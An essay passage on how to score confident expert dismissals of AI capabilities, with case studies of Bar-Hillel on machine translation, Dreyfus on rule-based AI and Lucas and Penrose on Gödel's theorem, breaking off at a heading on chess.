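# The track record of confident expert dismissals of AI capabilities

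## What counts as a dismissal and how to score one

In 1997 the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut told a reporter that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the Go master Lee Sedol, and Hut admitted to the same reporter, in an article that ran in the Deccan Herald, that he had been "way off".

Since the 1950s, philosophers, mathematicians, engineers and computer scientists have made statements like Hut's about artificial intelligence (AI). They have said that machines would never do certain things, or not for a very long time, and machines now do many of them. Over the same decades, other experts promised quick successes that did not come.

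The record also bears on risk scepticism, the view held by some experts today that the chance of catastrophic harm from AI is very low, or not worth acting on now. If experts have often been wrong about what AI could do, perhaps their doubts about its dangers deserve less weight. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a version of this argument, treating a decade of surprises about capability as a sign that risks are hard to forecast too. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson goes further and concedes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned of AI catastrophe, was right about the greatest challenge of the age and that Aaronson himself was wrong.

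Greater capability does not automatically mean greater danger, though. A forecast about Go concerns what a program can do, while a forecast about catastrophe also concerns what people do with the program, what it does unasked, and how well defences work. A person can therefore expect AI to become extremely capable and still be sceptical of the risk. A history of surprises is mainly a reason for wider error bars in both directions. Scoring the record fairly is harder than it looks, but it has to be done before anyone can weigh what the record implies about danger.

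### Open-ended, dated and method-bound dismissals

A dismissal is a confident statement, by a person with relevant expertise, that AI will never have a named capability or will not have it within a stated time. General complaints that AI is overrated do not count, because they name no capability. Doubt about forecasting itself does not count either, because it does not predict that AI will fail. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes sceptics of this kind, including the philosopher Margaret Boden, who think that nobody can meaningfully predict technology over the long term, or that such predictions should matter less than nearer ones. Hut is a marginal case of relevant expertise, since he knew the game but worked in astrophysics.

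Dismissals come in three kinds:

- An open-ended dismissal has no date. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) wrote out its general form: "you will never be able to make one to do X".
- A dated dismissal has a deadline. "No program will beat a Go champion before 2010" would have been one, and it would have been right.
- A method-bound dismissal concerns a technique. "Faster searching through moves will not be enough to win at Go" can stay true after a program that also learns from past games has won.

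An open-ended dismissal such as "No machine will ever do X" is a universal statement. No number of observations can verify such a statement, but a single genuine counter-instance refutes it. The philosopher Karl Popper made this asymmetry central to his account of science. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* is the law of conservation of energy, put as "There is no perpetual motion machine".

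A statement that machines will "never" do something can be refuted but never confirmed. In a hypothetical list of thirty such statements, machines might have refuted four by 1980, eleven by 2015 and twenty by 2026. That count can only rise, and the remaining ten can never be scored as correct. A tally of right against wrong will therefore find no right ones, whatever the quality of the original judgements. Undated promises that "AI will one day do X" have the opposite bias, because they can come true but can never fail.

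Dated dismissals don't have this defect and deserve more weight as evidence about the people who made them. "Never" statements that haven't been refuted also deserve some weight. Popper held that a theory gains corroboration, though not proof, by withstanding severe tests. Similarly, a "never" that has withstood forty years of serious attempts to refute it is better supported than one nobody has tried to refute.

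### What to record, and the five verdicts

Scoring a dismissal takes five pieces of information: the speaker and their field of expertise, the exact wording with its hedges, the test that settles the claim, when and how the claim was settled, and a verdict.

The speaker's field matters because a person's reputation can lend weight to claims outside their expertise. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, expect eminent physicists, chief executives and mathematicians to predict AI no better than anyone else. They suggest asking whether a prediction would still be persuasive if the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber had written it. Even expertise in the right field may not help much. Of 257 AI predictions from 1950 to 2012 in a database they used, 95 gave a date for the arrival of AI. Leaving out dates after 2100, the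 standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, and over a third of all the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years ahead of the time of writing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites this as grounds for calling the forecasters' record underwhelming. But those predictions were about human-level AI as a whole, where nobody gets feedback. An expert on translation software is better placed to predict what that software will do next year.

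The exact wording matters because people misremember their own failed predictions as successes. Armstrong and colleagues therefore judge the text as written at the time and disregard the author's later clarifications. Hedges count as part of the wording. Hut said that it "may" be a hundred years, which is weaker than "it will be", so a scorer who drops "may" makes the error look bigger than it was.

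When a dismissal is tied to a particular method, its score depends on how the machine succeeded. If the machine used a technique the speaker never considered, the speaker may have been right about the method they had in mind but wrong about the capability.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Refuted | A machine met the test, and did so before the deadline if there was one |
| Held | The deadline passed and no machine had met the test |
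| Right about the method only | The technique in question fell short, and a different one succeeded |
| Unresolved | No machine has met the test, and no deadline has passed |
| Not testable | No observable performance would count against the statement |

An open-ended dismissal can never receive the verdict "held", and some cannot be refuted either. Turing quotes a 1949 lecture by a Professor Jefferson, who said a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". No sonnet, however good, could show that a machine had met that condition. Turing suspected that many claims of the form "never do X" were this argument in disguise, so it is often worth asking whether the speaker would have accepted any performance as a refutation. Turing's list of popular Xs includes some that can be tested, at least roughly, such as "learn from experience" and "use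 words properly", and some that cannot, such as "enjoy strawberries and cream".

The result also depends on who does the scoring. Armstrong and colleagues split the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave them in random order to nine volunteers, who counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. Of the volunteers' 531 assessments, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false", 32% "false" and 11% unclassifiable, so 42% rated a statement as at least weakly true. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned gave scores of 102 out of 108 (94%) and 127 out of 147 (86%). Kurzweil was an optimist, but there is no reason to think that people who dismiss AI would score their own predictions more strictly.

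### Getting a testable claim out of an argument

Many dismissals are published as philosophy rather than forecasts, so a scorer first has to work out what, if anything, they predict. Armstrong and colleagues count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction and sort predictions into four types. The first, timelines and outcome predictions, gives dates for milestones. Scenarios are conditional claims, such as that mass unemployment will follow if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy. Plans are conditional on somebody carrying them out, such as the claim that one could build an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan. The last type, "issues and metastatements", covers obstacles to particular approaches, claims about the field as a whole, and claims that AI is impossible. Dated dismissals belong with the timelines, while most dismissals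 that are open-ended or limited to a particular method belong with the issues and metastatements.

Armstrong and colleagues also list six ways of arriving at a prediction. A causal model works forward from known causes, as in physics. A non-causal model extends a trend without explaining it; their main example is Moore's law, the steady growth of computing power. The outside view assumes that a case will go the same way as others that look similar. The remaining three are philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement. A single prediction often uses several of these. They trust models more than intuition, and they think the quality of expert intuition depends heavily on whether experts soon learn if they were right. The best-known dismissals of AI rest on philosophical argument or expert judgement, and neither gets much feedback about a machine that nobody has built yet.

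One proposed rule for scoring a philosophical argument is to look for the most reasonable falsifiable version of its claim. The scorer should not overstate a claim they dislike, or weaken one they favour to make it harder to falsify. The resulting version can be used even if the argument's author rejects it.

Their examples show how much of a dismissal can be lost when it is turned into a testable prediction. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a formula that in effect states its own unprovability within the system the machine uses. His conclusion sets no limit on what an intelligent machine could do, so nothing observable follows from it directly. Armstrong and colleagues extract from it the prediction that "Self-reference will be a problem with advanced AIs". Bruce Edmonds later showed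 that no intelligence can outperform all others in every possible circumstance. That result still allows a program that beats every human in every situation a human will ever meet, so it has almost no content as a forecast.

John Searle's 1980 paper on the Chinese room contains more that can be tested. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese producing perfect Chinese answers in a room by following written instructions, and argued that neither the person nor the room understands the language. He granted that a machine might behave exactly like a human, so the thought experiment is not testable. But the paper also contains a good method-bound dismissal. It attacks the AI programs of its day, which shuffled symbols with suggestive labels such as "red" and "block". Armstrong and colleagues extract from this the prediction that the people building such programs would not succeed with that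 approach, and they count it as correct.

A drawback of this rule is that an extracted claim is usually milder than the original, and so more likely to come true. For example, crediting Lucas with a forecast that self-reference would cause trouble would mean scoring a claim he did not make. The fair approach is to score the extracted claim under its own wording and leave the grand conclusion as "not testable".

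### Calibration

We can't tell much about a forecaster from whether one statement proved right. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance has not made a mistake if it happens, because such events should happen one time in ten. We can judge forecasters by their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match the frequency of events over many forecasts.

Suppose a forecaster names twenty tasks and gives each a 10% chance of being done by a machine within five years. If the forecaster is well calibrated, machines should manage about two of them. Four successes would still be consistent with good calibration, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see four or more about 13% of the time if the tasks are independent. Eight would suggest that the forecaster's probabilities were too low, since luck alone would produce eight or more only about once in 2,400 tries. A colleague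 who said flatly that machines would do none of the tasks has in effect given each a chance of zero, and a single success is enough to show that this was too low.

This arithmetic is hard to apply to AI for two reasons. First, the tasks are not independent. One new technique can solve a dozen of them in a year, so eight misses may come from a single mistake. Second, most famous dismissals come without a stated probability. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that all the predictors they studied were overconfident, but they base this on reading texts, not on comparing stated probabilities with outcomes. Measuring calibration requires surveys and forecasting tournaments rather than anecdotes, especially anecdotes that people retell because the speaker turned out to be wrong.

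### Disputes over whether a machine has met the test

People can dispute the result of even a clear test once a machine seems to have passed it, and they often change the standard. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics called chess relatively simple and named Go as the true test, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Google’s New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go* (January 2016). Hut's interviewer had written in 1997 that victory over a Go champion would be a sign of AI becoming "as good as the real thing". After AlphaGo's victory, the same reporter wrote in the Deccan Herald article that this no longer seemed so true. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's view that people downgrade each task a machine masters in order to keep humanity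 distinct.

Some of this movement is honest learning. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out in 2016 that AlphaGo could not transfer its skill even to a similar game with different rules, and few people in 1997 had expected a champion so narrow. Scoring a dismissal therefore requires separating two claims that people usually make together. "No machine will win at Go for a century" is a forecast, and AlphaGo proved it wrong. "A machine that wins at Go will have something like human intelligence" is a claim about what the test measures. Anyone may withdraw this second claim on better evidence, but the forecast is still wrong.

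The same separation helps with a dispute from late 2026. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used models from the AI company Anthropic to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that the proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, reply that mathematicians should want proofs that people can understand and share. They may well be right, but a forecast that no AI would prove the hypothesis is different from a forecast that no AI would produce a proof people can follow. The first forecast fails by the standard that applied when the proof appeared, since De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians widely regard formal proofs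 as a gold standard.

The opposite error is to declare success too early. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus recall the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which "passed" the Turing test, a test of whether judges can tell a machine from a person in typed conversation, by exploiting superficial cues and inexpert judges' gullibility. Their main target is a 2026 *Nature* article in which four academics at the University of California San Diego argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the breadth and flexibility of a human mind, had already arrived. According to a university news story by Erika Johnson, the four reason that current language models converse adequately and solve expert problems in several fields, and that nobody has to make revolutionary discoveries to be considered generally intelligent. Quattrociocchi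 and colleagues answer that this redefines a term that had always required reliability in unfamiliar situations. Some of their evidence soon became outdated, because AI had solved only isolated open mathematical problems when they wrote, but their point about definitions does not depend on it. A dismissal of "AGI" is very hard to score because the two sides disagree about what the term means.

Popper's remedy was that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". Naming a judge in advance does not supply those criteria. Under a 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, an expert panel must verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, but Scientific American asks how the panel will decide. Most older dismissals came with neither a judge nor a criterion. For those, Aaronson offers a rough substitute, which is to imagine sending the news back twenty years and ask whether people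 then would have accepted it as what they had in mind. This relies on imagining one's former self, which leaves room for self-flattery, but it ties the verdict to what the words meant when they were written. Where two fair readings of the words give different verdicts, the scorer should report both.

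## Arguments from principle: machine translation and human thought

Some experts dismiss an AI capability by arguing that the task needs something no machine can have. They don't have to predict how fast computers will improve, because they think better computers would not help. The best documented example comes from machine translation, where the argument was made by a man who knew the field better than almost anyone.

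The philosopher and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel started work on machine translation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in May 1951. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he wrote that when the field's first conference met in 1952, he was probably the only person in the world spending more than half his working time on the problem. He estimated that by the end of 1958, 200 to 250 people were working on it full-time, at a cost of about three million dollars that year. Many of them were aiming for what he called fully automatic, high quality translation, meaning output as good as an experienced translator's, produced without human involvement. After visiting almost all the major American research centres, he concluded that this aim was unreasonable.

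### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel's main argument is in an appendix to that survey, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). In his example, a boy called Little John finally finds the toy box he has been looking for, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel assumed that "pen" has only two meanings in English, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. He claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work out that this pen is a playpen, although any competent reader of English does so automatically. A program that cannot do this cannot translate the sentence into a language with separate words for the two meanings, except by luck or by a rule written for this one sentence, which would fail on the next example.

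Readers choose the playpen because they know roughly how big things are, and a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. The story gives no sizes, and no dictionary or grammar of the time contained them.

Bar-Hillel was attacking an idea from the 1949 memorandum that had started American research on machine translation. Its author, Warren Weaver, a director at the Rockefeller Foundation, had suggested that an ambiguous word becomes clear if enough of the words on either side are visible. Bar-Hillel agreed that this works for the intelligent readers authors write for. But he argued that a machine could process the whole paragraph, or even a whole book, and still lack the fact needed to determine the word's meaning.

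His colleagues usually replied that someone could simply give the machine the facts. Bar-Hillel answered that this would require "a universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". He argued that the facts people know are in a sense infinite in number. A person who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them all, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

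He didn't know how often such sentences occur, and he was ready to believe that some scientific articles contain none. But as long as they occur sometimes, he argued, a translation service that promises human quality will need a human post-editor to correct the machine's output. He also warned that early progress was misleading, because the last 20% of the work would take many times the effort of the first 80%, "with a few percent remaining beyond the reach of every conceivable effort".

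### How strong the claim was

Bar-Hillel opens the appendix by claiming that fully automatic high-quality translation will not come true "in the foreseeable future". But in the main text of the survey, he describes the appendix as an almost complete demonstration that the goal is unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether". A scorer has to treat these as separate dismissals, the first loosely dated and the second open-ended.

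Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) made the stronger claim. He wrote in *The Future of Machine Translation*, an article for the Times Literary Supplement, that the quality of autonomous machine translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators". He applied this even to scientific and technical texts, and said he was not qualified to discuss literature. He supported the claim with a rough calculation. A good translator might need two hours to translate a page of Russian science. If a hundred scientists read a machine's version instead, and each needs twelve minutes rather than six, the translator saves two hours but the readers lose ten hours in total.

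Anthony Oettinger, who ran the Harvard translation group, agreed. His analyser kept finding more possible readings of ordinary sentences than anyone had expected. For a sentence about people who apply for marriage licences "wearing shorts or pedal pushers" (a kind of trousers), it listed readings in which the licences wear the shorts or the applicants pedal something. Oettinger (1963) concluded in *The State of the Art of Automatic Language Translation* that "the outlook is grim" for anyone still hoping for fully automatic, high-quality translation.

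Bar-Hillel returned to the question in 1971, in his reflections for the *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, a US government-funded study that drew on 20 expert consultants. He treated quality as relative to the reader and the occasion, since a version too rough for one purpose may be good enough for another. This gave machines an easier target but did not settle whether they could meet a stricter standard.

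### The route he considered and rejected

Bar-Hillel (1951), in *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation*, had already named two ways a machine might resolve ambiguous words. It could store how often every sequence of two or three words occurs, or it could have a "learning" organ, which engineers were only beginning to build. He thought neither was feasible yet, since the two-word sequences of German alone probably ran into the billions.

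Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1953) estimated in *Machine Translation* that accurate automatic translation would take storage for "trillions of bits of information", programs that improve by learning, or some combination of the two. That was a good estimate. A modern language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 1.6 trillion bits, and it gets those numbers by learning.

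For the rest of the decade, Bar-Hillel left open the possibility that machines could learn to translate. Bar-Hillel (1959) still listed such machines among the basic problems that posed a real challenge. In his 1960 survey, he wrote that he did not believe machines unable to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", would ever translate consistently well. This dismissal did not extend to machines that could learn.

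He then dismissed that method too, in a lecture called "Why machines won't learn to translate well". Bar-Hillel (1962) listed five things a good translator needs: command of each of the two languages, general background knowledge, expertise in the subject, and intelligence. He had once hoped that authors might leave enough formal clues in their texts for a program to translate them as if it understood them, but "it just didn't turn out this way".

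He gave several reasons for thinking that learning would not rescue the project:

- The learning machines he knew of did very little. The perceptron, an early neural network, could learn to recognise patterns. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned only to re-rank strategies that Samuel had already given it, and never had to discover the rules of the game.
- Some researchers hoped that computers would find the rules of grammar by going over large texts and using induction, which means inferring general rules from examples. Bar-Hillel called this talk "quite irresponsible". Every attempt to formalise induction had failed, he said, and induction machines were "pipe dreams even more than autonomous translation machines".
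- Children do learn a language from a few hundred thousand utterances, but he thought they could do so only because hundreds of millions of years of evolution had built a special faculty for language into the brain. Until engineers could give a computer a starting state like a newborn's, they should forget about teaching it grammar.

These were reasonable things to say about the machines of 1962, but he took them too far. His own wording limited the claim to learning machines "as we know them today or foresee them according to known principles", while the Times Literary Supplement article, published the same year, said "never" without that qualification.

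### What happened to machine translation

For a long time events supported him. In 1966 a committee advising the US government, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and saw no immediate or predictable prospect of useful results. Oettinger was one of its members. American funding fell sharply and stayed low for more than a decade. Companies and public bodies kept using systems built from hand-written rules, mostly with people correcting the output. The best-known exception was Météo, which translated Canadian weather bulletins from the late 1970s with very little editing, but the ambiguity of "pen" does not arise in that kind of text. Macklovitch (1995) still called the 1960 argument "celebrated" and restated it in a stricter form, in which the machine needs to know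 the sizes of things and also to reason about what follows when one object is inside another.

The method that changed the field was close to the one Bar-Hillel had named in 1951. In the late 1980s Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM took the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French, and had a computer estimate from them how words in one language correspond to words in the other. To translate a French sentence *f*, their program looked for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of

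P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*).

The first factor is the probability that someone would write *e* in English, which the program estimated from counts of short word sequences. The second is the probability that the French counterpart of *e* is *f*. The program had no hand-written rules of meaning. Such systems still handled sentences like Bar-Hillel's badly, because a three-word window that ends at "pen" contains only "in the pen", so the word "box" has no effect on the count.

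Neural networks removed that restriction, and Google moved its translation service to them in 2016. A neural translator turns each word into a list of numbers and adjusts those numbers based on the other words in the sentence, however far away they are. Large language models, which learn to predict the next word from very large collections of text, do the same over whole documents.

In March 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese into English, meaning that raters' scores for the system did not differ significantly from their scores for human translators. Two groups soon found problems with the comparison. The raters had judged sentences one at a time, and when Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk asked professional translators to compare whole documents, the translators clearly preferred the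 human versions. Antonio Toral and colleagues pointed out that part of the Chinese text was itself a translation from English, which made it easier to translate back. The 2018 claim was therefore premature as a general statement about translation, and it does not mark the point at which Bar-Hillel was refuted.

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) gives a better record, because its organisers enter human translations in the same contest as the machines and human annotators mark the errors in both. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reviews the campaigns that used a detailed error scheme. The human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. That year, two human translations came sixth and ninth of 19 entries for English–German, and the human translations came eighth of 15 for English–Spanish and second of 15 for Japanese–Chinese.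 The organisers were still cautious, and included "MT is Not Solved Yet" in the subtitle of their report, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024).

Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues deliberately made the next test harder (*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2025). They used a program to pick out news, speech and social media texts that were likely to be difficult for machines, and chose opinion pieces over plain reports for the English news. They supplied whole documents, which met one of the main objections to the 2018 study. Professional annotators judged the results, and entries whose scores were too close to separate reliably were grouped together. The human translation was in the top group in only six of 15 language pairs, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in it in 14. Literary texts, which Bar-Hillel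 had declined to discuss, were the easiest for the machines, although the English sample was an amateur story from a fan fiction site. Speech was the hardest, probably because automatic transcription had already introduced errors.

Humans did better in the 2026 results. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, who had taken part themselves, recomputed the rankings from the released scores (*In the Blind*, 2026). Human translation from scratch ranked first among all 44 entries, whether scores were averaged over passages or documents. Human post-editing of machine output came eighth when averaged over passages, behind six competing systems, and second when averaged over documents. The lead looks small. Translation from scratch averaged 83.7 out of 100 on the passages where the team could compare it with their own entry, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged between 82 and 83 on a larger, different set. Human versions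 existed for only six of the 16 language pairs, so the overall ranking is a rough guide.

These human translations fall short of the best that people can do. Kim and colleagues found at least one marked error in 19% to 87% of the segments, depending on the language pair. Tom Kocmi, who leads the WMT evaluations, told the trade outlet Slator that claims of human parity are unreliable and that human evaluation needs better design. That is a good reason not to say that machines have overtaken translators in general. But Bar-Hillel claimed that machines would never *approach* qualified translators, and results this close are enough to refute that.

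### Which premise failed

Bar-Hillel was right that the words around "pen" do not determine its meaning, and that readers use knowledge from outside the text. He was also right that nobody could write that knowledge down. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project that attempted roughly that, and its staff entered common-sense facts and rules by hand for decades. Cyc accumulated millions of them but never gave computers a general understanding of ordinary text.

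The false premise was that a machine could get such knowledge only if people supplied it. Ordinary writing contains a huge amount of indirect evidence about sizes. It describes pens in pockets, toddlers in playpens, and toy boxes that people carry around or trip over. A network predicting the missing or next word in billions of such sentences makes fewer mistakes if its internal numbers reflect what fits inside what. Training adjusts the numbers in that direction without anyone having to state the rule. The infinite list of facts about chairs is no obstacle either, because the network computes an answer when a sentence calls for one instead of keeping a list, much as Bar-Hillel said people do.

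The "induction" over large texts that Bar-Hillel called a magic word turned out to work, and his abandoned hope about formal clues was close to the truth. Weaver's idea was half right, because enough surrounding words do resolve most ambiguities, but only if the machine has already been trained on a great deal of other text. Bar-Hillel's comparison with children was also partly right, since language models need vastly more text than any child hears, but he mistook this difference in efficiency for a barrier.

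A current language model will interpret "pen" as a playpen in the story of Little John. This is weak evidence, because the example has been in print for more than sixty years and the model's training data probably includes discussions of it. The WMT tests are stronger evidence, since their organisers collect recent texts to avoid overlap with the training data.

His practical advice lasted much longer than his prediction. People did have to post-edit machine output for decades wherever accuracy mattered, and in some fields they still do. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026) reports that, in a contest on translating scientific texts between English and Turkish, models still fell well behind human experts at following expert terminology, which is the fourth item on his list of what a translator needs. In the survey, Bar-Hillel also warned of output that was smooth, grammatical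 and wrong, because readers would have no sign of the error. That warning now looks more important than his pen example. Automatic quality scores now miss such errors too. When Kanojia and colleagues used these scores to choose the best of several machine translations, the chosen text was fluent but in the wrong language for 145 of 3,277 documents, often in Russian instead of Kazakh.

Scored one at a time, his claims come out very differently:

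| Bar-Hillel's claim | Kind | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 and 1960: no accurate, fully automatic translation in the foreseeable future | Loosely dated | Held, if "foreseeable" means a few decades |
| 1960: no imaginable program could tell which "pen" is meant | Open-ended | Refuted |
| 1960: programs that cannot learn will never translate consistently well | Method-bound | Right about the method only |
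| 1962: learning machines on known principles will not help much | Method-bound | Right about the method only, if this means the machines of 1962; refuted, if today's networks count as descendants of the perceptron |
| 1962: machine quality will never approach that of qualified translators | Open-ended | Refuted |

### Dreyfus and the limits of rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, then at MIT, extended Bar-Hillel and Oettinger's doubts to the whole of AI. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, he quoted Oettinger on the disappointments of machine translation and argued that they were typical. He argued that researchers in field after field had an early success with simple cases, announced that the rest would follow, and then got stuck. He also criticized the confident forecasts that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had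 made in the 1950s. Dreyfus expanded the argument into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972.

AI programs of that period worked mainly by applying explicit rules to a situation that programmers had described as a set of separate facts. Dreyfus thought that human intelligence works differently. He argued, roughly, that any real situation contains an unlimited number of facts, only a few of which matter, so a program needs rules to pick out the relevant ones. But whether a rule applies also depends on the situation, so the program needs further rules for applying the first ones, and those need rules in turn. In his view, people avoid this regress because they have bodies, needs and habits, and find themselves in situations that already make sense to them, rather than starting from neutral facts. A chess master sees at once which part of the board matters, and a listener hears an ambiguous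 remark in its intended sense without considering the others.

On this basis, Dreyfus sorted tasks in the book by how well computers could do them. He thought they could fully handle rote tasks and simple formal games. He thought they could only partly handle complex formal games such as chess, because there were too many possible moves to search and good players relied on insight to narrow them down. He thought digital computers working with rules and facts could not handle open-ended activities such as understanding everyday language.

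Dreyfus's remarks about chess became the most famous part of the dispute, and people often misquote them. In 1965 he wrote that no chess program could yet play even at amateur level, and he enjoyed pointing out that a ten-year-old had beaten one. As he later insisted, he was describing the programs of the day, not predicting that computers would never play well. In 1967 Seymour Papert of MIT arranged a game between Dreyfus and Mac Hack, a new program by the MIT programmer Richard Greenblatt, and Mac Hack won. AI researchers treated the game as a refutation, but a report on the programs of 1965 can be correct even if a better program appears in 1967. The game did show how quickly such a report can become outdated, and Dreyfus had clearly meant his readers to take his report as a sign of deeper limits.

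In their 2014 review, Armstrong and colleagues gave the RAND paper one of their most favourable assessments. They found nothing in Dreyfus's background that made him an expert on AI and regarded him as an intelligent outsider, but they judged him strikingly prescient. He had predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade, and he had identified the right difficulties: ambiguity, context, and the large unconscious part of human thinking. The AI researchers who mocked him ran into all of these over the next twenty years. The reviewers thought his main error was making his statements too extreme.

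His success is hard to reconcile with the view that expertise makes a forecast good. He succeeded partly because he used evidence the experts ignored. He looked at how earlier promises had turned out and assumed that new ones would go the same way, which requires no programming skill. He had also read the researchers' reports closely, including the parts where they admitted trouble.

Dreyfus's argument held up as a method-bound dismissal. Rule-based AI never achieved everyday understanding, and Cyc tested the approach about as thoroughly as anyone could ask. His wider claim fared worse, because language models run on ordinary digital computers and have no bodies, yet they translate, converse and follow ambiguous instructions. One defence of Dreyfus is that he objected to explicit rules about the world, which neural networks do not follow. He took neural networks more seriously than most of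 his opponents did, but in the book's 1992 edition he doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared something like a human body and human needs. That doubt has not held up, at least for written language. Whether such systems really understand what they write is a separate dispute, which performance alone may not settle.

### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

The most ambitious argument from principle uses a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules, and it is consistent if it never leads to a contradiction. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system leaves some truths unproved if it is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and a machine could list its axioms. For each such system *S*, there is a sentence *G* that in effect states "*S* does not prove this sentence". If *S* is consistent, it cannot prove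 *G*, so *G* is true.

Lucas based his 1961 argument on this sentence. A computer that follows fixed rules is equivalent to some formal system, so there is a sentence *G* that it cannot prove. A human can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that *G* is true. Lucas concluded that, for any machine, a human can do something it cannot.

Most logicians think the argument fails at the second step. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* *S* is consistent, then *G* is true, and the machine can prove that conditional too. To assert *G* itself, a person has to know that *S* is consistent, and nobody would know this about a system complicated enough to match a human mind. Hilary Putnam had made this objection in 1960, before Lucas published. C. H. Whiteley added in 1962 that people have similar blind spots, and offered the sentence "This formula cannot be consistently asserted by Lucas". Everyone except Lucas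 can consistently assert it, but no one concludes that Lucas is less intelligent than other people.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He held that mathematicians see why a statement must be true, that no computation can reproduce this insight, and that the brain must therefore depend on physical processes that no computer can simulate. Unlike Searle, Penrose expected a machine's lack of understanding to eventually limit what it could do. This makes his position easier to test than Searle's or Lucas's.

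A fair testable version of the argument is that computers will not prove major theorems that need new mathematical insight, though neither Lucas nor Penrose put it in those words. That claim is now refuted, since AI has found proofs of several famous conjectures, including the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge produced with Anthropic's models in November 2026. A defender of Penrose could reply that mathematicians worked with the AI on some of these proofs and that it had learned from human mathematics. Both points are true, but human mathematicians also learn from one another, and such proofs would require no "insight" only if the word meant something very elusive.

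Gödel's theorem shows that every sufficiently strong formal system has some truths it cannot prove. This limit applies to every program, but it has almost no bearing on how good at mathematics a program can become, because the theorems mathematicians care about nearly always have proofs inside the standard systems. When a computer checks a proof step by step, it confirms that the proof lies within such a system.

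### From an obstacle to an impossibility

Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus each described a real obstacle well, in some respects better than the people trying to build the machines. Each then went from arguing that no known method could overcome the obstacle to claiming, with much weaker support, that no method ever would. Lucas and Penrose began from a proven limit but misapplied it. These cases suggest that an argument from principle may explain why current methods fail without reliably predicting what later methods will do, a pattern that should be tested on other cases.

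Four famous arguments are too few to establish that, and people remember them partly because later events contradicted them. They do suggest first checking how the author of a new argument of this kind considers the alternatives. When Bar-Hillel ruled out machines that learn, he discussed two working examples, a simple pattern recogniser and a checkers program.

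## Judgements from experience: chess and Go

Bar-Hillel and Lucas gave reasons that other people could check. Forecasts of when a machine would win at a board game usually relied on a strong player's or programmer's feel for the game or for the state of the field. Such forecasts are hard to argue with, but match results make them easy to score.

### Chess

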